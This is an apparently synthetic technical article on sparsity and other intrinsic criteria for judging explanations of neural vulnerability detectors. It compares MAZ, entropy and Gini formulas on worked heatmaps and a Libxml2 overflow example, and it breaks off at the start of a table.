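# Sparsity and other intrinsic criteria for judging explanations of neural classifiers

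## How a classifier's verdict becomes highlighted lines

An explanation method takes a neural classifier and one input, and scores each part of the input by its influence on the classifier's verdict. Sparsity measures how few parts the explanation marks as relevant. It is one of the intrinsic criteria, which measure an explanation's quality using only the classifier and the explanation, without knowing the correct answer. These criteria are easy to compute and work on any dataset, and researchers commonly use them to rank explanation methods.

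Vulnerability detection in source code is a good place to examine intrinsic criteria because outside evidence exists there, such as whether a program crashes at a certain line. *Hunting for Truth* (Ganz, Rall and colleagues, 2023) describes the practical problem that the field has many competing explanation methods, and each highlights different code for the same finding.

### The detector

A vulnerability is a software defect that lets an attacker violate the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system with a crafted input. Older tools look for such defects by rule. Flawfinder, an open-source scanner, matches source code against a list of risky C functions such as `strcpy` and sorts the hits by risk. Developers instead train a neural detector on examples of vulnerable and non-vulnerable code. The detector then maps a new piece of code x to P(vuln | x), the probability that x is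 vulnerable. A threshold turns this probability into a verdict. Users can move the threshold to trade false alarms against missed bugs (Ganz, 2023, *Software Defect Localization Using Explainable Deep Learning*).

The verdict often covers a whole function and comes without a reason. It is also wrong fairly often. Ganz and colleagues tested four detectors on the same data and found accuracies from 68% (VulDeeLocator) to 81% (LineVul), with Devign and ReVeal in between. An analyst who is told only that a two-hundred-line function is vulnerable still has to read all of it.

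Detectors represent code in different ways. VulDeePecker treats it as text. It cuts programs into snippets of 50 tokens (words and symbols), replaces variable names with placeholders, and feeds the sequence to a recurrent network. LineVul also works on tokens, but uses a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. ReVeal and Devign work on graphs. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery* (Ganz, Härterich and colleagues, 2021) describes how such a graph is built. It starts from the abstract syntax tree, which has the function at the root, elements such as if-statements below it, and variable names among the leaves. Further edges record the order of execution and the flow of data between variables. A graph neural network gives every node a list of numbers, updates each list several times using the numbers of neighbouring nodes (eight times in ReVeal), and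 then pools all the nodes into one prediction. These graphs are large, with a median of 333 nodes and 1,132 edges in the ReVeal data.

### An overflow in Libxml2

Libxml2 is a C library for processing XML documents. Ubuntu's *CVE-2016-1834* (2016) lists a heap-based buffer overflow in the library's `xmlStrncat` function, which can write outside the memory reserved for it. In versions before 2.9.4, a crafted document can trigger the flaw and crash the program or let an attacker run their own code.

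`xmlStrncat` appends one string to another. Ganz and colleagues print it with a helper function, `xmlStrlen`, in a numbered listing of 34 lines. The helper adds one to a counter for each character in a string (line 6) and returns the counter (line 8). The counter is a signed integer, usually 32 bits, so it cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. On most machines, adding one more makes it a large negative number. In `xmlStrncat`, line 23 stores the returned value as `size`. Line 26 requests a memory block of `size + len + 1` characters, where `len` is by then the length of the string to append. Line 31 calls `memcpy` to copy that string into the block, starting at position `size`.

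Suppose the first string is so long that the counter has wrapped round to −5, and the second string has 10 characters. Line 26 then reserves 6 characters, and line 31 writes 10, starting five places before the block begins. The program crashes there or, worse, continues with corrupted memory.

Jumde (2016), in *Bug 763071*, fixed the function by adding a check, shown at lines 24 and 25 of the listing, that returns nothing if `size` is negative. In the thread under the original bug report, pjumde's *heap-buffer-overflow in xmlStrncat* (2016), David Kilzer called the patch a stop-gap and said the comprehensive fix would change the return type of `xmlStrlen` so that the count could not overflow. Daniel Veillard, who handled the bug for the project, refused to make that change because it would break other software built on the library. The error starts at line 6 and surfaces at line 31, but the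 repair was made at line 24 for compatibility. An explanation could reasonably highlight any of these lines.

### From the verdict to a heatmap

An explanation method gives each part of the input a number, called a relevance score, and the scores for one input make up a heatmap. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, write the heatmap as a vector r = (r₁, …, r_d), with one entry for each of the d parts of the input. Parts with positive entries count towards the prediction, and parts with negative entries count against it. White-box methods compute r from the weights inside the network, while black-box methods need only its outputs.

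The simplest white-box method, Gradients, sets rᵢ = ∂y/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output y changes with input part xᵢ. Integrated Gradients averages this gradient along the straight line from a neutral baseline input, such as all zeros, to the real input, then multiplies the average by the change in xᵢ between the two. SmoothGrad averages gradients over many noisy copies of the input. GradCAM combines the values in a late layer with the gradients of the output with respect to those values, so its scores are based on features the network has already computed. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the prediction backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the input, keeping the sum of the scores the same in every layer.

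LIME is a black-box method. It makes several hundred copies of the input with random parts set to zero, runs the classifier on them, and fits a weighted linear model to the results. The model's coefficients are the relevance scores. SHAP does the same with a different weighting, which makes the coefficients Shapley values, used in game theory to divide a payout fairly among players. LEMNA, a method for security applications, fits a mixture of several linear models instead of one.

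Two other methods work only on graph networks. GNNExplainer runs a new search on each graph to find the edges and node features that carry the most information about the prediction. PGExplainer trains a separate network once for the whole dataset and then uses it to estimate the importance of edges in any new graph.

LineVul and VulDeeLocator have built-in explanations. LineVul takes its line scores from attention, the weights that determine how strongly each token influences the others inside a transformer. Researchers disagree about whether attention explains anything. Ganz notes that researchers have altered attention scores without changing the prediction, which suggests that the scores were not the reason for it.

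Different methods can estimate different quantities. A gradient describes the effect of a small change to the input, while LIME describes the effect of deleting parts of it. A network's output can change a lot in one case and barely in the other, so two heatmaps may disagree even if both were calculated correctly.

### From the heatmap to lines

An analyst wants an explanation to point to lines of code. This is easy for a detector that takes tokens, because each token is on a known line. It is harder for a graph network, whose scores are on nodes or, with GNNExplainer, on edges. Ganz and colleagues convert GNNExplainer's edge scores by giving each node the harmonic mean of the scores on its adjacent edges. Nodes can also overlap in the lines they cover. In `xmlStrlen`, the node for the counter covers only line 6, while the node for the function declaration covers all nine lines of the function.

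Without a correction, large nodes would outweigh small ones. Ganz and colleagues (2021) found that the root node of the syntax tree collected relevance from the nodes beneath it. When they removed the root nodes and ran the detectors again, accuracy fell by 8% for one detector, 5% for ReVeal and not at all for Devign. The detectors evidently relied little on the root node, and the researchers concluded that the emphasis on it came from the explanations.

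The 2023 paper corrects for this when converting node scores to line scores. Ganz and colleagues record each node's first and last line and divide the node's score by the number of lines it spans. They then walk down the tree from the root to the leaves, adding each node's reduced score to every line the node covers. Suppose the declaration of `xmlStrlen`, which spans nine lines, has a score of 0.9, the node for line 6 has 0.5, and all other nodes have 0. The division gives line 6 a score of 0.6 and the other eight lines 0.1 each, so line 6 stands out. Without it, line 6 would have 1.4 and the others 0.9 each. Finally, Ganz and colleagues scale the line scores to the range from 0 to 1 and highlight the k lines with the highest scores.

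Ganz and colleagues set k to 10 in their experiments. They want a small number because every extra line takes the analyst time to review. In 2021 they had instead used the top 10% of the graph's nodes. A fixed k covers a different proportion of each function: ten lines would include all nine lines of `xmlStrlen` but only a small part of a function with several hundred. The researchers also chose to divide by span, which is not part of SmoothGrad or GradCAM, so the lines an analyst sees as GradCAM's picks depend partly on the conversion.

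For the Libxml2 flaw, Ganz and colleagues show fewer lines than that, one to three per method. SmoothGrad, GradCAM and GNNExplainer all explain the same verdict by ReVeal, while LineVul explains its own verdict.

| Line | What the code does | Highlighted by |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | adds one to the counter; the overflow happens here | SmoothGrad |
| 8 | returns the counter | SmoothGrad |
| 14 | checks whether there is anything to append | LineVul |
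| 23 | stores the returned count as `size` | GradCAM, LineVul |
| 24–25 | the later repair | none |
| 26 | reserves the memory block | GNNExplainer |
| 31 | copies the string with `memcpy`; the crash site | LineVul |
| 32 | writes the end marker of the new string | GradCAM |

(Ganz and colleagues once write "lines 4 and 8" where they elsewhere give 6 and 8 for SmoothGrad. This looks like a slip, since line 4 only tests for the end of the string.)

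They count line 23 as a good indicator and place line 26 close to the crash. They rightly call line 32 a definite false positive, because a program that has crashed at line 31 never reaches it. They also dismiss line 8, which seems too hasty. Line 8 returns the wrapped count from `xmlStrlen`, and Kilzer's preferred repair would have changed the type of that return value.

### Why the choice needs a criterion

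The three methods applied to ReVeal highlighted no line in common when explaining the same verdict on the same function. This is only one example, but Warnecke and colleagues had already measured agreement between methods across whole datasets. They ran six methods (Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA) on four security systems and took the ten highest-scoring features from each explanation, or fifty for one malware detector with very long inputs. They then computed the overlap between every pair of methods, defined as the number of shared features divided by the number taken.

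The top features differed considerably between methods, and on VulDeePecker all six produced different top tens. The lists may still overlap, but a small overlap would not be evidence of agreement, because a VulDeePecker snippet has 50 tokens and two random picks of ten would share two on average. Warnecke and colleagues did see some similarity between methods, but concluded that one method cannot simply be swapped for another.

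In one of their examples, a short program fills a string with a harmless call to `wmemset`, then uses `memmove` to copy 100 characters from it into a space reserved for 50. Integrated Gradients marks `wmemset` as important to the detector's verdict. LIME marks `memmove` instead and gives `wmemset` a negative score, meaning it counts as evidence against a vulnerability. A programmer would agree with LIME, since the faulty size is in the `memmove` call. But if the network relied on `wmemset`, the explanation from Integrated Gradients is the correct one.

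Explanations can be judged on at least two criteria. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the classifier relied on, and veracity, as Ganz and colleagues call it, is how well the highlighted lines match the real vulnerability. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Ganz and colleagues compare veracity to soundness in conventional program analysis, where an analyser is sound if the properties it claims for a program hold.

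Ganz and colleagues define a criterion as a function that assigns a number to an explanation method; on a given dataset, the method with the higher number is better. Intrinsic criteria relate the explanation to the classifier without considering the task. One is sparsity. Another is descriptive accuracy, which measures how far the classifier's performance falls when the parts ranked most relevant are removed. Ganz and colleagues say that intrinsic criteria measure suitability, meaning an explanation's potential to be interpretable in practice. Extrinsic criteria use outside knowledge, such as where a program crashes, and only they can test veracity.

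In vulnerability detection, Ganz and colleagues hold that veracity is arguably more important than suitability. This is persuasive for an analyst looking for a bug, but less so for someone auditing the detector. Warnecke and colleagues found features unrelated to security that contributed strongly to the predictions in all four of their systems. An explanation that exposes such a feature is useful to an auditor because it points away from any real flaw.

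The main argument for intrinsic criteria is that knowledge of which lines matter is tedious to collect and often doesn't exist. Even where it exists, someone has to decide what counts as the right line. For CVE-2016-1834, judging by the crash site favours LineVul, which marked line 31, while judging by the origin of the overflow favours SmoothGrad, which marked line 6. Requiring the repaired lines, 24 and 25, would fail all four methods, because those lines did not exist in the vulnerable code.

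## How sparsity is computed

Sparsity is computed from only the heatmap or the list of highlighted lines, so it doesn't require deciding which line is the right one. Researchers value it because an analyst has time to read only a limited number of lines, but they have not agreed on a formula. At least seven are in use, and some rank the same heatmaps in opposite orders.

Three invented heatmaps for a ten-line function illustrate the differences. In heatmap A, one line has a score of 1.0, another has 0.9 and the other eight have 0. In heatmap B, one line has 1.0 and the other nine have 0.45. In heatmap C, one line has 1.0 and the other nine have 0.1. Most readers would probably call A the sparsest, since only two lines have nonzero scores, and B the least sparse, since every line has a substantial score.

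### Counting the marked lines

The simplest measure of sparsity is the number of lines an explanation highlights, and fewer lines mean a sparser explanation. Ganz and colleagues define sparsity this way in their 2023 paper. On the Libxml2 overflow, GNNExplainer's explanation is the sparsest, with one line, and LineVul's is the least sparse, with three.

A heatmap gives every feature a score, so counting the relevant features requires a cut-off. Warnecke and colleagues give an example from DAMD, a detector that reads an Android app as a long sequence of bytecode instructions. They scaled the scores in two explanations of the same malicious app to between −1 and 1 and kept the features above 0.2. This left 14 features to inspect with LRP and 2,048 with LEMNA.

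The fraction form divides the count by the size of the input. If an explanation marks |m| of the |M| parts of an input, its sparsity is 1 − |m|/|M|, so a higher value now means a sparser explanation. The Libxml2 listing has 34 lines, so highlighting one line gives 0.97 and highlighting three gives 0.91. Researchers average these values over the dataset.

On very long inputs, the fraction form gives nearly equal scores to explanations of very different lengths. DAMD's dataset includes apps with about 520,000 features. In an app of that size, LRP's 14 marked features would give 0.99997 and LEMNA's 2,048 would give 0.996, although LEMNA's list is 146 times as long.

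### Mass around zero

Warnecke and colleagues wanted a measure that uses the scores themselves and does not depend on a single cut-off. They scale the scores to the range from −1 to 1, build a normalised histogram h of them, and calculate the mass around zero (MAZ):

MAZ(t) = ∫ h(x) dx, from x = −t to x = t, for t between 0 and 1.

The curve shows the share of scores within a distance t of zero, which reaches 1 at t = 1. For a sparse heatmap, the curve rises steeply near t = 0 and then stays flat, because most scores are close to zero. For a dense heatmap, it rises later or more slowly. A's curve starts at 0.8, stays there until t reaches 0.9, and ends at 1. B's curve stays at 0 until t reaches 0.45 and then jumps to 0.9. C's curve makes the same jump at t = 0.1.

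Ranking explanation methods requires a single number. Warnecke and colleagues used the area under the curve, as did Ganz and colleagues in 2021 when they adapted MAZ to the nodes of code graphs. A larger area means a sparser explanation. In their 2023 paper, Ganz and colleagues kept the name MAZ but used only one point on the curve. They scaled the line scores to the range from 0 to 1 and used the fraction form, reporting the share of lines that scored below 0.5.

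Sparsity at a single threshold and the area across all thresholds can rank two heatmaps differently. At a threshold of 0.5, A has a sparsity of 0.8 because eight of its ten lines score below the threshold. B has a sparsity of 0.9 because nine of its ten lines score 0.45, just under the threshold. B is therefore sparser at 0.5, but A is sparser by area, with 0.81 compared to 0.495 for B.

### What the area under the curve measures

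There is a much shorter way to calculate the area. Take one line with a scaled score s. The line is outside the window until t reaches |s| and inside it from there to t = 1. While it is inside, it adds 1/n to the height of the curve, where n is the number of lines. It therefore adds a strip of height 1/n and width 1 − |s| to the area. Adding up the strips for all n lines gives

area = (1/n) Σ (1 − |sᵢ|) = 1 − mean of |sᵢ|.

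If the raw scores all have the same sign and the scaling divides them by the largest, this becomes

area = 1 − mean/maximum.

So the area under the MAZ curve is 1 minus the average scaled score. A's and C's scores both add up to 1.9, so each heatmap has a mean of 0.19 and an area of 0.81, even though A has two strong lines and C has one strong line and nine faint ones.

The identity also explains a 2021 result from Ganz and colleagues, who gave the nodes random scores from a uniform distribution as a baseline. Such scores average about half their maximum, so the area should be about 0.5, and the measured areas on their three detectors were 0.51 to 0.52. An explanation can also be denser than this random baseline. For example, LEMNA's area on VulDeePecker was 0.416, so the average token had 58% of the maximum relevance.

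Researchers who work on images have proposed what looks like a different measure. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) defines the sparsity of a saliency map, which is a heatmap laid over an image, as

sparsity = S_max / S_mean,

the highest score divided by the average score. A high ratio indicates that the map focuses on a small part of the image. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025), in *Explaining What Machines See*, a review of explanations for object detectors, list the same ratio. For scores of one sign it equals 1/(1 − area), so it is the MAZ area on a different scale. A and C both get 5.26, and B gets 1.98.

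The ratio and the area always rank two individual heatmaps in the same order of sparsity, but their averages over a dataset can rank two methods differently. Suppose one method gets areas of 0.9 and 0.1 on two functions, while another gets 0.6 on both. The second method has the higher average area, 0.6 against 0.5. The first method's ratios are 10 and 1.1, and the second's are both 2.5, so the first has the higher average ratio, 5.6 against 2.5. A few extremely sparse explanations greatly raise a method's average ratio.

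### Where the identity is only approximate

The reported areas are approximations. In 2021, Ganz and colleagues evaluated the curve at only six values of t: 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A MAZ curve rises in steps, and six points can miss where a step falls. If an analyst adds a point at t = 0 and joins the points with straight lines, B's area is 0.575 instead of 0.495. A gets 0.825 and C gets 0.845, so C appears slightly sparser, although their exact areas are equal. The handling of the end points also affects the result. For perfectly uniform scores, the average height of the curve between 0.05 and 1 is 0.525, so end-point handling could account for the extra hundredth or two in the random baseline.

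Scores of mixed sign cause a larger distortion. When a heatmap had both positive and negative scores, Ganz and colleagues did not divide by the largest. They replaced each raw score x with

(M − m)·x / ((M + m)·x − 2·M·m),

where M is the highest raw score and m is the lowest. This maps M to 1, m to −1 and 0 to 0. The most negative score always becomes −1, however weak it was.

If one of the nine lines with 0.1 in heatmap C had −0.1 instead, the formula would scale that score to −1 and the remaining eight scores of 0.1 to 0.38. The area would fall from 0.81 to 0.50, the level of random noise. It would still equal 1 minus the mean absolute scaled score, but the scaled scores would no longer be proportional to the raw ones. Dividing by the largest absolute value instead would leave the area at 0.81. Two methods could therefore differ in measured sparsity mainly because one of them produces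 negative scores.

### Entropy and the Gini index

Entropy and the Gini index need neither a threshold nor a division by the maximum. Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022), in *BAGEL*, a benchmark for explanations of graph networks, use entropy. They divide each score by the sum of all scores, so that the results add up to 1 like probabilities, and calculate

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

When sparsity is measured by entropy, a lower value means a sparser explanation. Entropy is 0 when one part of the input has all the relevance, and it reaches its maximum, log |M|, when all |M| parts have equal shares. Rathee and colleagues prefer entropy to the fraction form because it handles both hard masks, which include or exclude each part, and soft masks, which give each part a graded score.

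For a hard mask with k marked parts, each share is 1/k and the entropy is log k, so entropy ranks hard masks the same way as the plain count. With natural logarithms, raising e to the power H gives an effective number of lines. A has an entropy of 0.69, equivalent to 2.0 equally relevant lines. C has 1.73, or 5.7 lines, and B has 2.26, or 9.6 lines. Entropy therefore distinguishes A from C, which the MAZ area cannot do.

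Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, applied the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, to the absolute values of relevance scores. They used it to compare classifiers, not explanation methods. They hypothesized that networks trained to withstand small malicious changes to the input would have much sparser explanations than ordinary networks trained with a penalty on large weights, at similar accuracy.

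To calculate the index, sort the d absolute scores in ascending order, so that v₍₁₎ is the smallest and v₍d₎ the largest. Then

G = 1 − 2 Σ (v₍ₖ₎ / ‖v‖₁) · (d − k + 0.5)/d,

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute scores. The last factor is largest for the smallest scores, so relevance on low-ranked lines pulls the index down. If all scores are equal, G is 0. A gets 0.81, C gets 0.43 and B gets 0.10.

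*Smaller is Better* (2025), on AI systems in vehicles, and *H-Sets* (2026), on image classifiers, use the same formula. For a heatmap with a single non-zero score, it gives 1 − 1/d, not 1 as both papers state. The difference is negligible for an image with thousands of pixels, but a function of ten lines cannot score above 0.9. The MAZ area has the same upper limit. *H-Sets* also describes v₍ₖ₎ as the k-th largest score, which conflicts with its ascending sort. Sorting the scores in descending order would give the right magnitude but the wrong sign, −0.81 for A.

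The case for the Gini index rests on six properties that Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, want from any such measure. They name some of them after what happens to the distribution of wealth:

- **Robin Hood:** moving relevance from a stronger line to a weaker one lowers sparsity.
- **Scaling:** multiplying every score by the same number changes nothing.
- **Rising Tide:** adding the same amount to every score lowers sparsity.
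- **Cloning:** duplicating the whole set of scores changes nothing.
- **Bill Gates:** making one score very large raises sparsity.
- **Babies:** adding parts with a score of zero raises sparsity.

According to *Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph* (2016), the Gini index was the only one of the fifteen measures Hurley and Rickard compared that had all six properties.

Comparing heatmaps A and C tests the Robin Hood property, because taking 0.8 from A's second line and giving 0.1 to each of its eight empty lines produces C. The Gini index falls and entropy rises, so both reflect the loss of sparsity. The MAZ area stays the same. The share of lines below 0.5 rises from 0.8 to 0.9, which indicates greater sparsity even though relevance has spread out.

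| Measure | Sparser when | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lines scoring 0.5 or more | lower | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of lines below 0.5 | higher | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Area under the MAZ curve | higher | 0.81 | 0.495 | 0.81 |
| Maximum divided by mean | higher | 5.26 | 1.98 | 5.26 |
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | lower | 0.69 | 2.26 | 1.73 |
| Gini index | higher | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

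In *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, Akhtar (2023) groups the Gini index with two measures of "complexity" and says that all three are concerned with conciseness, despite their different names. That describes their purpose fairly, but it does not make sparsity figures from different papers comparable. Readers need the formula behind any reported "sparsity" figure.

### Scaling and outliers

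After picking a formula, a researcher still has to make several choices, each of which can change the sparsity score even when the classifier stays the same.

Dividing by the maximum makes every scaled score depend on the highest raw score. Suppose the top line in B had a raw score of 4.5 instead of 1.0, while the other nine stayed at 0.45. Dividing by 4.5 scales those nine to 0.1, which turns B into C. The area rises from 0.495 to 0.81, although only one raw score changed and the order of the lines is the same. The Gini index and entropy also indicate more sparsity, but by both measures the new heatmap is still much less sparse than A.

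Hurley and Rickard's Bill Gates property says that a sparsity measure should rise as one very large score grows even larger. This is reasonable if the analyst's tool shades each line by its score, because the line with the outlying score would then stand out much more clearly. If the tool only lists the top lines, the analyst sees no difference. In code graphs, the root node of the syntax tree is a likely outlier.

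Some scaling procedures subtract the lowest score before dividing, so that the scores run from exactly 0 to exactly 1. This turns B into one line with 1 and nine lines with 0, the sparsest heatmap possible, and raises its area to 0.9. A already contains zeros, so its area stays at 0.81. A phrase such as "scaled to the range from 0 to 1" can describe either procedure, and the choice between them reverses the order of A and B. If the raw scores run from −1 to 1, this procedure also gives a line with no influence a score of 0.5, which counts as relevant because it is not below the 0.5 threshold.

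### The threshold

B also shows that a small change in the threshold can change the sparsity score sharply. Nine of its ten lines count as irrelevant at 0.5 but none do at 0.4, so its sparsity drops from 0.9 to 0. A scores 0.8 at both thresholds. Warnecke and colleagues' threshold of 0.2 would rank C first with 0.9, A second with 0.8 and B last with 0, an order that neither the 0.5 threshold nor the Gini index produces.

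The area under the MAZ curve avoids choosing a single threshold because it averages the share over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This makes it a safer summary than the share at one arbitrary threshold. However, it gives every threshold equal weight, including values near 1 that nobody would use to select lines, so it reflects what an analyst does less closely.

### Nodes, lines and the length of the function

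For a graph network, researchers can measure sparsity over the nodes or over the lines of code. In the earlier example of `xmlStrlen`, the node scores were 0.9 for the function declaration and 0.5 for line 6. If the function has twenty nodes, the same output from the explanation method has a MAZ area of 0.92 over the nodes, 0.74 over the lines with the correction for large nodes, and 0.32 over the lines without it.

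The two papers by Ganz and colleagues measure sparsity differently. GNNExplainer's sparsity on ReVeal was 0.73 in the 2021 paper, measured as an area over graph nodes, and about 0.75 in the 2023 paper, measured as the share of code lines scoring below 0.5. The similarity of these values is not evidence that either paper's procedure would reproduce the other's result.

Some of these measures also depend on the length of the function. If B's ten lines are part of a 100-line function and the other 90 lines score 0, the share below 0.5 rises to 0.99, the area to 0.95 and the Gini index to 0.91. All three exceed the values for A in its ten-line function, even though the analyst has ten relevant lines to read with B and only two with A. Entropy stays at 2.26 because a line with no relevance adds nothing to the sum.

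Entropy lacks the Babies property for this reason. It also lacks the Cloning property, since duplicating every score raises it by log 2. For someone reading code, these may be advantages. Entropy and the plain count reflect how much there is to read, while the other measures reflect how much of the function an analyst can skip. Both are useful to know. A method that leaves ten lines to read out of 100 has arguably achieved more than one that leaves two out of ten, because it lets the analyst skip 90% of the lines rather than 80%.

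The effect of length is weaker when researchers compare methods on the same functions, because the lengths are then the same for every method. It is a more serious problem when they compare results between programs, or between detectors that divide code into different units. Even on the same functions, short ones affect the average area more, since one fully relevant line lowers the area by 0.1 in a ten-line function and by 0.01 in a 100-line function.

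### When the number of lines is fixed

The 2023 paper keeps the top ten lines of each function, so the plain count is 10 for every explanation method, or the length of the function if it is shorter. The fraction form doesn't distinguish the methods either, because it is 1 − 10/n for a function of n lines, which gives 0.71 for 34 lines and 0.95 for 200. The 2021 rule, which keeps the top 10% of nodes, would give about 0.9 every time.

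The definition in the 2023 paper therefore cannot rank the methods in the paper's own experiment. Ganz and colleagues measured the share of scores below 0.5 in the full heatmap, before selecting the top ten lines. This share measures how concentrated the scores are, not how many lines an analyst has to read, which is ten in any case. With heatmap A, eight of those ten lines would have no relevance.

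The count and the concentration can lead to opposite conclusions about the same method. Ganz and colleagues call GNNExplainer the sparsest method on the Libxml2 example, but rank it among the two worst on the threshold measure across their test programs. These results don't contradict each other, because one function is not a fair sample of a method's behaviour. Still, readers will misunderstand the second result if they think it refers to the number of highlighted lines.

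The measurement would match the definition more closely if the number of highlighted lines could vary. For instance, a tool could highlight the fewest lines that cover 90% of the total relevance. Ganz and colleagues gave a figure of this kind in 2021, noting that Integrated Gradients spread about 90% of the importance over roughly 60% of the nodes in the ReVeal data. Under the 90% rule, A would need two highlighted lines, while B and C would need nine each.

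Giving every method the same number of highlighted lines, such as ten, still makes it fairer to compare them on other criteria, such as descriptive accuracy or closeness to a crash. If one method may highlight three lines and another thirty, the second has more chances to include the line that matters. But the researchers have then chosen the number of lines themselves, so it cannot also be a result of the experiment.

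## Why fewer highlighted lines are thought easier to understand

A sparsity score measures a property of a heatmap, so its value to an analyst depends on whether people find sparser heatmaps easier to understand. Ganz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they expect fewer relevant lines to be easier to interpret, and cited Warnecke and colleagues in support. Warnecke and colleagues had assumed that an analyst can process only a limited number of features. Two other arguments for short explanations, one from logic and one from cost, do not rely on this assumption.

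### Limited attention

Warnecke and colleagues argue that a security analyst cannot investigate a large set of features at once, whereas in computer vision a person can examine the whole picture. In their example from DAMD, the Android malware detector, LRP left 14 features to inspect and LEMNA left 2,048. If an analyst needed ten seconds for each feature, LRP's list would take a little over two minutes and LEMNA's almost six hours.

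The two explanations in this example differ in more than length. LRP also did far better than LEMNA on descriptive accuracy across the DAMD data, with an area under the curve of 0.504 against 0.983 (lower is better), so an analyst would have reason to prefer LRP even if reading took no time. An analyst using LEMNA also would not have to read all 2,048 features. Reading only the top 14 would be enough unless they were the wrong features or many scores were so close that their order meant little.

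Psychology offers some support for a limit. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory. But an item can be large. The letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA, and an experienced C programmer may read the four-line loop in `xmlStrlen` as one item, "count the characters". A limit of seven items is therefore not a limit of seven lines, and Lage and colleagues say that only experiments can settle how sparse an explanation should be.

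### The whole input as an explanation

In *BAGEL*, Rathee and colleagues give a logical argument for sparsity. The complete input determines the classifier's output, so an explanation that marks everything is perfectly faithful but useless.

Their own measures of faithfulness illustrate the problem. One of them, sufficiency, is

sufficiency = f(G) − f(G′),

where f(G) is the classifier's score for a class when it sees the whole graph G, and f(G′) is its score when it sees only the part G′ that the explanation marks. A value near 0 means that the marked part is enough to produce the original prediction. If the explanation marks the whole graph, G′ equals G and the difference is exactly 0. Another measure keeps the marked features, replaces the others with random values drawn from the data, and records how often the verdict stays the same. With everything marked, there is nothing to replace,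 so the verdict stays the same every time. A method could get a perfect result on both measures by highlighting the entire function.

Sparsity prevents a method from gaining by marking more lines, but that is no reason to prefer three lines to ten, since both leave out at least 95% of a 200-line function. This argument for sparsity also does not apply when researchers give every method the same number of lines, as Ganz and colleagues did in 2023, because no method can then mark more than another.

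Rathee and colleagues add a separate, empirical claim that people find shorter explanations easier to analyse. They concede that judging explanations ideally requires human studies, and offer *BAGEL* as a fast check for developers to run beforehand.

### The cost of review

Long explanations would take more time to read than short ones even if readers understood both equally well. Ganz points out in his dissertation that no tool that analyses code without running it can find every defect and avoid every false alarm. Someone has to sort real findings from false ones by hand, and developers have little time for it. Suppose a detector flags 200 functions and an analyst spends 15 seconds on each highlighted line. At ten lines per function, the work would take more than eight hours; at three, it would take two and a half.

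Ganz and colleagues made the same point about code graphs in 2021, when they wrote that an explanation marking hundreds of nodes has no practical benefit. This is hard to dispute at that size but less clear for small numbers, because the calculation assumes that the analyst reads only the highlighted lines. An analyst who cannot reach a decision from three lines will read on, perhaps through the whole function. The analyst's real workload is everything they read before deciding, which a sparsity score does not measure.

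### Two features or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether simpler models help people. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 3,800 laypeople recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results.

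Some participants saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. In each group, some saw the coefficients and others saw only the predictions. The researchers chose almost all of the apartments so that both models gave the same rounded prediction and only the presentation differed.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. Those who were shown a model guessed what it would predict, saw the actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients guessed the predictions best. People who saw all eight coefficients did worst, behind even those who saw no coefficients. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower apartment prices, gave the same results. These results are good evidence that fewer visible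 parts make a model easier to predict.

It did not lead to better decisions, though. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so following it would have helped them. But those who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients departed from its predictions about as much as those who saw the eight-feature model without coefficients. In the first experiment, the two-feature group did report slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

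The researchers also tested whether people could catch the model's errors. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, both models predicted far too high a price because they added $350,000 for each bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients corrected this error less than people who did not. The number of features did not appear to have a strong effect, and the last experiment used only the two-feature model. For a security analyst, catching errors is probably the most relevant of the three tasks, because recognising a false alarm means noticing that the detector is wrong.

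Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, and seeing the coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting the error. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a message in red saying the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved their estimates, and among those who saw it, the coefficients again made no significant difference.

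The limited-attention argument predicts information overload. But the remedy that worked in the fourth experiment was adding a sentence that pointed to the right place, without removing anything. An explanation with two badly chosen lines might therefore help an analyst less than one with five lines that include the crucial one.

Another reason for caution in applying these results to heatmaps is that a heatmap may be incomplete. The two-feature model used only two features, so its short description was complete. A neural detector may rely on forty lines while the explanation shows three, and a reader who predicts the detector's output from those three will sometimes be wrong because of the lines left out.

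### Longer rules and slower answers

Lage and colleagues varied the length of explanations directly. They recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk, 150 for each of six experiments. In each experiment, they analysed only the 52 to 70 people who met the inclusion criteria, mainly by passing a set of practice questions. Participants read lists of rules describing which foods or medicines suited a fictional alien, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge.

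Each participant did three kinds of task: predict what the system would recommend, check a recommendation against the rules, and say whether changing one observation would change the answer. In the two experiments on length, the lists had 2, 5 or 10 lines. Other experiments varied how often a condition appeared and the number of new concepts, such as a named combination of symptoms that later rules refer to.

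| Change to the explanation | Extra seconds, food | Extra seconds, medicine |
|---|---|---|
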